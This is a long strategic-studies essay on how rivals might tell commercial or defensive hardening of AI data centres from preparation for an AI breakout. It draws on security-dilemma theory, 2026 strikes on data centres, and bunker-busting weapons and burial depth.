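A rival that doubts a promise not to fortify will look for evidence in the facilities themselves. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem with weapons, the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer often make others less safe, even if all of them want only security. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that people can bar their windows without alarming anyone except criminals, while governments can rarely protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

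Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether observers can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. He combined the two into four possible worlds:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma remains, but all states may be able to feel secure |
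| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

Exposed AI projects seem to belong in the top left of Jervis's table, because they are easier to sabotage than to protect and outsiders can't easily tell what they are for. Successful hardening would move them to the top right. Jervis expected that move to help, because each state's preparations would then add more to its own security than they took from anyone else's. This may not be true of AI, because a missile-proof training campus makes its owner safer from sabotage but does nothing to protect the rival from the system inside. The rival would gain more from a move down the table, where it could recognize a breakout project.

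States tend to assume the worst when they can't read a rival's motives. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser, who developed Jervis's theory, calls this a logical error because a state that has learned nothing new should not change its opinion. However, his Foreign Affairs article *Fear Factor* (2024) explains how protection can look like greed when it exceeds what an observer thinks necessary. When President Obama shifted more American forces to East Asia, China saw the move as hostile because it believed the forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes.

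### Why AI is especially hard to read

Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and both are built into so much of the economy and the armed forces that an inspector trying to tell them apart would learn many unrelated secrets. Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into civilian and military uses, but it is used in few parts of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors can visit a power reactor without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft.

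Biotechnology has the same two problems as AI. According to War on the Rocks, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. AI may be even quicker to convert because the change is mostly in software. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that an operator could turn a network of farm-monitoring drones to battlefield use in hours.

Their distinction between civilian and military AI only partly addresses a rival's worry. A private company with no military customers could make the breakthrough the rival fears, and an army could use AI mainly to schedule repairs. Even if every military system were labelled perfectly, the rival would still be uncertain about the most important projects.

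### What a rival could look for

The strength of the physical protection suggests which attacker the builder has in mind. Guards, blast walls and nets against small drones are useful against terrorists, but stopping a major power's missiles would take deep rock or very good air defences. Satellites can photograph walls and missile batteries, but depth is harder to judge, as the differing estimates for Fordow showed. A builder may also choose a deep site for reasons other than protection, such as the low price of a disused mine.

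What the protection covers is usually more informative. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up four terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary drives and needs almost no power. A site that serves users sends and receives a lot of data, and its workload rises and falls with the time of day. A large training run draws power steadily for weeks and sends out very little data. An intelligence agency could therefore compare a site's electricity use with the traffic on its cables. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this kind of distinction so that they don't sabotage consumer services by mistake. But the same chips can often both serve users and train models, and an operator can reassign them overnight. Automated AI research is particularly easy to miss, because much of it consists of running finished models, as consumer services do.

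Empty space underground can show that a builder plans to expand. Hendrycks and colleagues think that adding ten times as many chips to a buried data centre would be prohibitively difficult, so a builder that expects to need them has to dig the extra halls at the start. Analysts could estimate the size of the halls from the heaps of excavated rock, then compare it with the power the site uses. Unused space may still be innocent, because data centres are growing so fast that any company building underground would want room to expand.

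Most data centres have backup generators, so the important question is how long a site could run without the grid. At about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site needs 1.2 million litres to run for two days and 54 million to run for three months. The larger supply would need a conspicuous tank farm and would suggest that the owner expects to keep working through a long attack. A site with its own power station is harder to interpret, because a company may build one to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

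Cooling reveals how much computing a site is doing even if the chips are underground, because the heat still has to get out. Removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. Infrared cameras might detect the warm discharge or the cooling towers, but the heat wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

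Military ownership is an ambiguous warning sign, though outsiders can sometimes establish it from contracts, land records or the guards' uniforms. Jervis similarly notes that states become more alarmed by transport facilities with no commercial value, because only an army could want them. But an army-run data centre might help a state retaliate by processing early warnings of a missile attack. Private ownership isn't very reassuring, because a government can take control of a company's project or quietly direct it.

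Hiding a project's existence or purpose is more troubling than hiding details of its physical defenses, such as the thickness of a roof. Jervis argues that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a breakout also depends on surprise. But concealment doesn't always indicate offensive intent, since missile submarines hide to survive and AI developers hide their methods from competitors. Rivals may also never discover a carefully hidden site.

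Protection that tightens just after a project reaches an important capability, such as doing AI research without human help, can suggest preparation for breakout. The start of excavation is poor evidence, because a bunker takes years to build and its owner may have approved it before the capability existed. Sudden changes, such as moving chips underground or barring foreign staff, are better evidence of current plans. Even these are ambiguous, because a more capable model is also a better target for thieves. Coincidences are also common. If developers announce a major advance every two months, every building project will start within a month of one.

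A builder's willingness to admit inspectors can help answer all these questions, but refusal is weak evidence because inspection reveals so much. Vaynman and Volpe think that checking an advanced model properly would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Many harmless companies would refuse for that reason. A narrow inspection can give false reassurance, since it shows only what one site was doing on the day of the visit.

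### Three invented facilities

The table below applies these signs to a commercial cloud region (a cluster of data centres that rents out computing), a buried state laboratory and a small underground vault.

| | Cloud region | State laboratory | Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Blast walls and guards | 80 metres of granite | 80 metres of rock, in an old mine |
| Known contents | 300 megawatts of chips serving customers | 100 megawatts of chips, purpose unknown | Stored weights, code and 2 megawatts of chips |
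| Room to grow | Some, above ground | Halls for another 300 megawatts | None |
| Power | Grid, with two days of diesel | Its own power station | Grid, with a month of diesel |
| Owner | Company | Armed forces | Company |
| Secrecy | Very little | Purpose is secret | Location is secret |
| Timing | Walls went up after a drone attack abroad | Chips arrived soon after a research advance | Opened soon after the company's best model |
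| Inspection | Allows customers' auditors | Refuses | Refuses |

The laboratory looks most like a breakout project, but several of its features could follow from a single decision. A government that wanted any important facility to survive a missile attack might bury it, give it its own power, put the army in charge and turn inspectors away. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance that the laboratory is a breakout project at 30%, and each of these four features is twice as common in breakout projects as in others. The rival's estimate rises to 87% if it treats the features as independent evidence, but only to 46% if it counts them once because they all follow from the same decision. The empty halls and the timing are better evidence, because a missile-warning centre wouldn't obviously need either.

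The cloud region has three times the laboratory's current computing power, though it looks harmless. Its owner could switch much of that power to AI research in a weekend, and satellite images would show no change. The danger is limited because blast walls wouldn't stop missiles, so the rival could still disrupt the work if it learned of the switch in time.

The vault is the hardest to judge. Its depth and secrecy are suspicious, but it has far too little power for a frontier training run, and any prudent company keeps backups. Its importance depends on what other computing facilities the owner can use. Suppose an attack destroys the company's main campus, and it would take two years to rebuild the campus and another six months to repeat the lost training. The vault would cut the total delay from 30 months to 24. If the company could also rent the cloud region, the vault would cut the delay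 from six months to weeks, because the company could restart from the stored weights. A rival therefore couldn't tell from inspecting the vault alone whether it was an archive or the core of a project that could survive an attack.

### Does the distinction fail in principle?

A sceptic could say that better intelligence would not solve the problem, because any protection strong enough to keep a major power from stopping a harmless project would also keep it from stopping a breakout. Even if the builder wants only safety today, the protection will still be there if a later government wants dominance.

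Jervis reports a similar objection from Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman in the disarmament talks between the world wars, who said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Fortifications can also help an aggressor by making it safer to expand elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France couldn't enter German territory and would change their foreign policies.

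Glaser gives a closer parallel in his Foreign Affairs essay, where he argues that even purely defensive weapons in Taiwan would threaten China because they would make the island harder to coerce or invade and might encourage it to declare independence. A rival that fears an AI project can likewise object to its bunker because of what the protection would make possible, even though the bunker has no offensive use. Jervis classed the hardening of missile sites as purely defensive because it doesn't make a first strike easier, but hardening a training campus does make a breakout easier to complete.

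The best reply builds on the one Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, gave to Madariaga's side in the disarmament talks. Simon accepted that nobody could draw a fine line between offensive and defensive arms, but said that practical people could still recognize clear cases on either side. For AI, it is useful to distinguish protection that lets a builder recover after an attack from protection that lets it keep advancing during one. Guards, spare electrical transformers and backups of weights mostly help a builder recover, while a buried campus with its own power and room for many more chips lets it keep advancing. The campus is much more threatening to a rival that fears being overtaken within months, because an attack would no longer interrupt the work.

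Governments can also create visible differences where the technology itself provides none. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos at remote sites, while civilian agencies still launched liquid-fuelled rockets from open pads. Hardening had made the missiles easier to distinguish from the space rockets. AI developers could similarly keep backups and customer services at sites that physically couldn't support frontier training.

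This reply doesn't work for the buried campus. If a site is strong enough to withstand attack by a major power and large enough to train the most advanced models, its construction can't show that its owner will never attempt a breakout. The reply would also weaken if developers learned to train such models with much less computing power, or if a finished model in a vault could already give its owner a decisive advantage.

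Cheaper protection could also make motives harder to judge. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, states of every kind adopt defensive postures, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its intentions. If burying a data centre became easy, a builder that wanted to reassure its rival might have to leave its most valuable campus exposed.

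## Commercial data-centre protection mistaken for strategic hardening

Almost every data centre has some protection, which its owner usually paid for to avoid losing customers. A rival that treats generators, spare sites or thick walls as signs of a breakout could therefore suspect companies that have never thought about deterrence. Until recently, few of those companies worried about anything worse than accidents and intruders. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres, and owners also began to think about missiles and drones.

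### What operators normally protect against

Operators mostly worry about interruptions. A contract that promises service 99.99% of the time allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, so an operator can't wait for the electricity company to repair a fallen line. One fault can also affect many people. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes a glitch at an Amazon site in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025 that led to more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banks and government offices.

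Operators therefore duplicate almost everything. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, has spare power, water and network connections at its sites. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge* that AWS also divides each region into at least three zones, far enough apart that a local accident should affect only one, but all within 100 kilometres of each other. If a storm or fire shuts one data centre, others take over its work.

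Customers and insurers push operators in the same direction. A bank may refuse to rent computing from a company that keeps data and its only backup in the same building, and an insurer may charge less for a roof that can survive a hurricane. Guards, fences and cameras keep out thieves and the occasional saboteur, but they would not stop a missile. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observes that large operators plan for natural disasters but don't build their data centres to cope with military threats.

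### Ordinary features that look military

In *Data Center Warfare* (Modern War Institute at West Point, June 2026), Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe data centres as nondescript warehouses with industrial-scale backup generators. An analyst searching for a secret military site might expect it to look much the same.

Duplicate sites are more ambiguous. A bank's spare site and a breakout project's would both hold copies of valuable files, and both might stand half empty until something went wrong. A concrete shell built to withstand tornadoes also gives some protection from blast, and a satellite picture doesn't show which danger the engineers had in mind.

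Data centres already occupy disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026), from the Russian trade press, links to news of a Swedish company's plan to put a data centre in a Second World War bunker and of another that opened inside a working mine in the Dolomites. Such places are cool and easy to guard, and companies don't have to pay to excavate them.

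### Iranian strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Backup generators could not keep one of the UAE sites running because the fire department shut them off along with the main supply, according to an AWS customer notice quoted by 404 Media.

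Six months later, AWS said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept only in that zone. AWS's whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The damage there had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying their data to other regions.

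In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an Amazon cloud centre in Bahrain and called the attack an action against "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company. Vogt and Kollars add that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and that Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. In July the Guards again claimed to have destroyed an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, according to NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain*. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented when the report appeared.

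### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a Russian strike on 25 September damaged a Datagroup data centre in Kyiv, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day, Russia hit a Cosmonova data centre in the city, forcing it to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

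Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. They then hit a Sberbank site on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October, according to *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the Yandex strikes a response to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the Yandex strikes but said that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion", according to Kanchwala's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (2026).

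The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) cites an estimate by the newspaper Kommersant that full repairs could take up to six months. In November, Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and had permanently lost the rest.

*Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex moved its work to other data centres after the first strike. But the company had rehearsed losing only one of its six sites and was unprepared to lose the use of three within four days. Planning for accidents usually treats them as separate events. If three sites each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, all three will fail together about once in a million months, but an attacker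 can target all three.

The damaged Yandex sites supported taxis, payments and glucose monitors for people with diabetes, and they also housed the supercomputers that train the company's AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that Russia will struggle to replace the American-designed chips in those supercomputers, but expects little effect on the global AI race because Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of what a state would do to stop a breakout, though they do show that the same building can be both a commercial site and an important AI site.

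The Council on Foreign Relations also says that the Sberbank site was still under construction. The bunker at Watten was unfinished too when it was bombed, but Ukraine was already at war with Russia and was hitting finished data centres in the same fortnight, so nothing suggests that it was hurrying to strike the Sberbank site before it was completed.

### How owners are responding

Customers in the Gulf may now ask AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google to promise that such disruptions won't happen again. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that any of them reasonably can and points to the rising cost of insuring property in the region. Iran's security chief warned in October that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. *ServerNews* mentions that Microsoft hinted in April that it might build protected data centres.

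Companies can also respond by moving or copying their data, which looks much less military. Russian firms have been seeking backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, a report from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Ukraine had already stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm from Russia's attacks.

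Governments may push companies further. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritize dispersal and treat data centres as critical infrastructure. UNIDIR notes that the laws of war require states to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians from attack, and asks whether this could mean separating civilian data centres from military ones or adding protection. A state that did either for purely humanitarian reasons would still make its data centres look more military.

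### The UAE's redesigned campus

The clearest example of a change of plan is in the United Arab Emirates. President Trump's visit in 2025 led to an agreement to build a five-gigawatt AI campus there with American companies. It would have about five times the power capacity of the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle. The original plan put the whole campus on one 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi.

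Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising this plan. The campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground. Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, might be built inside mountains. The designers were adding interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and were likely to use blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. The first one-gigawatt phase was expected to continue on its original site with some extra protection from air attack.

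The changes aren't final, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to settling on a new plan or how they would affect costs and timetables. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

The war explains nearly all of the features that would make the redesigned campus look alarming by the signs of breakout discussed earlier. Parts of the campus could sit under deep rock, have missile defences and hold military data, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, controls G42. *Guerre en Iran* (Rochefort, 2026), a report in the French technology press, compares how designers must now plan such sites to planning a military base. But officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its neighbours, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video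 naming the campus as a possible target.

The war gives the UAE an obvious reason to want protection from Iran. China might still worry about that protection, because the campus is meant to run on American chips and serve American AI companies. Interceptors bought to stop Iranian drones would also complicate an attack by anyone else.

### Military interest in buried computing

Armed forces also want protected computing, and they may buy it from the same companies as commercial customers. *ServerNews*, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, reports that two American firms, Traysar and Armada, have formed a partnership and plan to explore burying data centres for military command, communications and AI. Armada makes data centres in portable modules, and Traysar has a truck-mounted drilling platform, Terminus, for building underground facilities. The companies would link the buried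 sites into what they call a "Sovereign AI Grid", so that no vital task depended on a single location.

Armada's largest module is rated at 10 megawatts, so matching New Carlisle's capacity would take more than a hundred of them. A few buried modules could run finished models for a headquarters, but they couldn't train a frontier model. In the nuclear comparison, they are closer to a hardened command post than to a fortified training campus.

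An observer may see only a drilling truck and some crates, and a mining company that wanted secure computing near a remote site could plausibly buy the same equipment. If drilling proves quick, a rival might also have too little time to learn what a buried module is for before the work is finished.

Vogt and Kollars argue that data centres are now "key terrain", a military term for ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it. They want commanders to plan how to defend these sites as well as use them, and planners to consider sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes. If armies follow this advice, soldiers and air-defence batteries will appear at privately owned data centres. Their presence would show only that the government values the site, which could host a large payment system or a breakout project.

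### What hardening reveals once companies do it too

In the earlier signalling example, a rival first put the chance that a project was a breakout bid at 0.3, raised it to 0.53 when the project hardened, and attacked. The example assumed that builders planning a breakout harden with probability 0.8 and other builders with probability 0.3. If war, insurers and worried customers raised the probability for other builders to 0.7, then out of 100 projects, 24 breakout bids and 49 others would harden. The chance that a hardened project was a breakout bid would then be 24/73, or about 0.33. Attacking a half-built bunker is worthwhile only if that chance is above 0.375, so the rival would wait.

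| Probability that a harmless project hardens | Hardened projects that are breakout bids | Exposed projects that are breakout bids | Does the rival attack a half-built bunker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 9% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 53% | 11% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 33% | 22% | No |

When data centres are also hardened for commercial reasons, a rival has less reason to be alarmed by a bunker or reassured by an exposed site. A builder that left its project unprotected to prove its peaceful intentions would lower the rival's estimate of the probability that it is hostile only from 30% to 22%.

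Commercial hardening can also hide a breakout project. When few harmless projects harden, the rival attacks all 45 hardened projects, 21 of which are harmless, and stops about 19 of the 24 breakout bids. When most harmless projects harden, the rival attacks no hardened projects during construction. This spares the harmless projects, but it also protects all 24 breakout bids, because their bunkers are finished and an attack is pointless by the time the rival can identify them. A government that feared a breakout might therefore object to commercial bunkers even if it believed that most of their owners were honest.

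The margin is narrow, however. If every builder planning a breakout hardened under this cover, 30 of the 79 hardened projects would be breakout bids, or 38%, which is just enough to make an attack worthwhile. A rival that initially put the chance of a breakout bid at 35% instead of 30% would also reach 38% on seeing a bunker. Commercial hardening mostly stops a bunker from adding to a rival's suspicion, and does little to reduce existing suspicion.

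How common harmless hardening is depends on where the project is and what kind of protection it has. A figure of 0.7 is plausible for blast walls and a second site in a country within range of Iranian drones, but much less plausible for a campus in the American Midwest or central China. Vogt and Kollars note that a location inside either country protects a data centre from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks, so a company there has less commercial reason to armour its buildings. The projects that matter most to the two leading powers may therefore be where hardening is still most suspicious.

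Deep burial is also hard to justify commercially. If Hendrycks and colleagues' rough cost estimate is right, a company could rebuild a destroyed one-gigawatt site several times for the price of burying one. It would lose business while it rebuilt, and it might not be able to get new chips. Even so, most companies would probably build a second site rather than bury one. If a company did bury a large training campus, the decision would need another explanation, such as government funding or a suitable mine that made burial unusually cheap.

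A rival can also misjudge how strong the protection is, and in this model ordinary commercial protection provokes a strike only if the rival is wrong about both its purpose and its strength. Suppose the rival sees new blast walls and wrongly concludes that the chance of a breakout bid is 53%, but correctly judges that the walls will lower an attack's chance of success only from 0.8 to 0.7. Attacking now is worth about 13 and waiting about 21, so the rival waits, because it will still be able to attack later. A deep mine is more dangerous in this respect, since a rival that misread its purpose could be right that it was losing the chance to attack.

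A commercial motive for protecting a data centre doesn't make the AI project inside it harmless. A rival that learned a company's insurers had required the protection would still not know what the company intended to do with its AI.

### Has any government made this mistake?

There appears to be no public case of a government mistaking a company's ordinary protection for preparation for a breakout. The attackers of 2026 gave other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such sites in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Russia's defence ministry said that Ukrainian data centres processed intelligence for the armed forces. Ukraine described its strikes as retaliation. None of these statements mentions walls, generators or spare sites.

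The Iranian and Russian claims are a partial parallel, because both governments said that commercial buildings had a hidden military use. The idea has some basis, since *Fortune* notes that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence functions that use Anthropic's Claude. But UNIDIR found no public information showing whether the sites Iran hit were supporting military operations. Iran and Russia also had a reason to make the claim whether or not they believed it, because a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

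Iran threatened the UAE campus in April, before the plans to bury parts of it came to light in September, so a misreading of those plans does not explain that threat either. The United States may have misread Libya's tunnels at Tarhuna, but those were a government project rather than a commercial one.

Nobody has yet observed a government mistaking commercial data-centre protection for strategic hardening, but this is only mildly reassuring. Until 2026, commercial data centres had very little protection to misread, and a government that drew the wrong conclusion might keep it in a secret assessment or act on it through covert sabotage.

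## Bunker-busting weapons and deeper burial

A rival that sees a bunker under construction can develop a weapon that will reach the finished bunker, instead of attacking early or giving up. This makes waiting safer for the rival, as better bombs would have done for Israel in 2012. But the builder may respond by digging deeper, and the rival may then want an even better weapon.

Such a sequence is an action-reaction cycle if each side's steps cause the other's. Robert McNamara, then the American defense secretary, popularized the idea in a 1967 speech about nuclear arms. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had put it into equations before the Second World War. In his model, a country's stock of arms *x* grows at the rate *ky* − *ax* + *g*. Here *y* is the rival's stock, *k* is how strongly the country reacts to it, *a* is the restraining effect of cost, and *g* is a standing grievance.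 If both countries have the same values, with *a* at 1 and *g* at 10, each country's stock levels off at 20 when *k* is 0.5 and at 100 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the stocks never level off.

Two countries can also arm at the same time for unrelated reasons, such as a new technology or an air force with money to spend. In 1974 Wohlstetter attacked McNamara's account of an arms spiral on these grounds, pointing out that American spending on strategic weapons had been falling for years while the spiral was supposedly under way. The order of events is therefore weak evidence of a cycle. The evidence is stronger if one side changed its plans after learning what the other had done, tailored the change to what it learned, and would probably not have acted otherwise.

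### From the GBU-28 to the GBU-57

During the 1991 Gulf War, American bombs couldn't reach Iraq's deepest command bunkers, so engineers built a heavier one, the GBU-28, in a few weeks, using surplus artillery barrels as casings. It weighed about 2,100 kilograms, and the Air Force dropped two on a bunker near Baghdad just before the ceasefire.

The origins of the GBU-57, the 13,600-kilogram bomb that the United States used on Fordow in 2025, are less clear. Munitions experts told NPR that its designers had Iranian sites like Fordow in mind (*The U.S. could use 'bunker buster' bombs in Iran*, 2025). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar account after the strikes, saying that a Pentagon weapons specialist had studied pictures of Fordow in 2009 and that the United States then had no weapon able to destroy it.

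But the Pentagon was already working on the bomb by 2004 and tested it in 2007. In July 2009, it asked Congress for money to speed up the work, citing the needs of American commanders in the Pacific as well as the Middle East, because North Korea also had deep tunnels. Fordow probably sped up the bomb's development and influenced its later improvements, but it is unlikely to have been the original reason for building it.

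American officials were open about the bomb's limits. In January 2012 Panetta told The Wall Street Journal that the Pentagon was "still trying to develop" it, and the newspaper reported that planners doubted it could destroy Iran's deepest sites. Axios' *The U.S. could join Israel's war with Iran* (2025) reports that by 2015 the Air Force described its purpose as "reaching and destroying" weapons of mass destruction in well-protected facilities. After the 2025 strikes, Caine said the bombs at Fordow had worked as designed. According to CNN, he also told senators that the United States hadn't used them at Isfahan because the tunnels there were too deep.

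South Korea has developed its own weapon for North Korean bunkers, the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a warhead of about eight tonnes. It first displayed the missile in October 2024. North Korea had been tunnelling for decades by then, so its tunnels alone don't explain the timing. Until 2017, an agreement with the United States limited the weight of South Korea's missile warheads.

The US Air Force plans to replace the GBU-57 with the GBU-76 Next-Generation Penetrator. Shephard's *US Air Force seeks additional suppliers of bunker bomb warheads* reports that the Air Force will award up to four contracts for the large casings that both bombs need. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is looking for alternatives to ever heavier and faster bombs. *Pentagon looks to reinvent the bunker-buster bomb* (Peck, 2026) describes the agency's interest in steering and amplifying the shock waves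 that pass through rock.

### Nuclear penetrators

A nuclear bomb can destroy some bunkers that no conventional bomb can reach. The United States has one type built to burrow before exploding, the B61-11. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, traces it largely to a single target, a Russian command bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Designers converted an existing bomb into the B61-11 in about 15 months in 1995 and 1996. The speed and the specific target make this another fairly clear case of a weapon built in reaction to a buried bunker.

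In 2003 the Bush administration began studying a more capable weapon, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld insisted that it was only a study, but the 2005 budget request projected $484.7 million over five years if work went ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters*, critics thought the weapon would make nuclear war more likely and encourage other countries to seek nuclear weapons to deter an American attack. Congress halved the project's funding for 2004 and provided nothing for 2005. The administration dropped its request in October 2005, and Congress paid for a $4 million study of a conventional penetrator instead.

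Foreign bunkers were still just as deep after this decision, so domestic politics can stop a reaction even when the threat remains. But the interruption was temporary, and the United States has been working on a new nuclear bunker buster since at least 2022. Its nuclear weapons agency told Trevithick that it aimed to stop adversaries from putting their most valued assets "beyond the reach of America's nuclear forces". In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed $77.1 million for a bomb called the B94, which is probably the same weapon.

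### Why depth favours the defender

How far a bomb penetrates depends mostly on its speed, its weight relative to its width, and the strength of the ground. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005), a study that Congress requested, estimates penetration with an equation fitted to test results. In this equation, depth rises almost in proportion to speed, but only with the 0.7 power of the bomb's weight per square metre of cross-section.

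The GBU-57 is about 80 centimetres wide. Scientific American puts its energy on impact at 800 to 900 megajoules, which implies a speed of roughly 350 metres a second. For these figures, the equation gives depths of about 57 metres in silty clay, 9 metres in weak rock and 5 metres in medium-strength rock. By this estimate, the bomb could reach the 60 metres often cited in press reports only in soft ground. The Council warns that bombs sometimes go 50% deeper in rock than predicted, and the explosion damages rock beyond where the bomb stops. Even so, a hall under 100 metres of granite has a wide margin of safety.

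A bomb's penetration increases much more slowly than its weight. Doubling all its dimensions makes it eight times as heavy but increases its penetration by only about 62%. To double the GBU-57's penetration by size alone, engineers would need a bomb of some 265 tonnes, which no bomber could carry. A missile can hit much faster than a falling bomb, but a faster impact is more likely to break the weapon. In the Council's calculations, one design could survive hitting weak rock at 1,200 metres a second but medium-strength rock at only 700.

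Nuclear weapons reach deeper but have limits too. The Council calculated that a 300-kiloton penetrator could reliably destroy targets down to about 200 metres, and a one-megaton weapon, more than three times as powerful, down to about 300. Most of the underground command centres and missile tunnels in the study were less than 250 metres deep, but a few were as deep as 500 or even 700.

Builders can often add depth by tunnelling farther into a mountain. Under a 30-degree slope, another 87 metres of level tunnel puts 50 more metres of rock overhead. If a large tunnel costs $50,000 a metre, extending four of them that far would cost about $17 million. The projected cost of the nuclear penetrator before manufacturing was 28 times as much.

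This comparison overstates the defender's advantage, however, because one type of weapon can threaten many sites. The Council thought that more than 100 sites could be targets for the nuclear penetrator. If 100 owners each spent $17 million to escape it, the total would be $1.7 billion, well over the weapon's projected cost. Depth is also cheap only if the builder chooses it early, because the owner of a finished bunker would have to dig new halls.

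### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran's deepest known nuclear site is under a mountain beside Natanz that Western analysts call Pickaxe. In July 2020 an explosion, widely attributed to Israel, wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Salehi announced that Iran would build a replacement "in the heart of the mountain", according to Israel Hayom's *What is Iran's secretive Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). Estimates of the site's depth range from 78 to 145 metres, and most analysts put it at about 100.

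The site is good evidence that Iran was reacting to an attack, because Iranian officials named the attack and promised a better-protected replacement. But the attack was sabotage, not an air strike. Guards and searches stop saboteurs better than 100 metres of rock does, so Iran was presumably also thinking about bombs. It may not have chosen the depth to defeat the GBU-57 in particular, since any hall near the middle of a tall mountain would be very deep.

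Iran did not obviously speed up work on its mountain facilities south of Natanz after the strikes of June 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, examined satellite pictures taken up to that September and saw a site in the late stages of construction, with better security but no expansion or acceleration. Iran had, however, begun covering the entrances of an older tunnel complex nearby with concrete slabs and soil.

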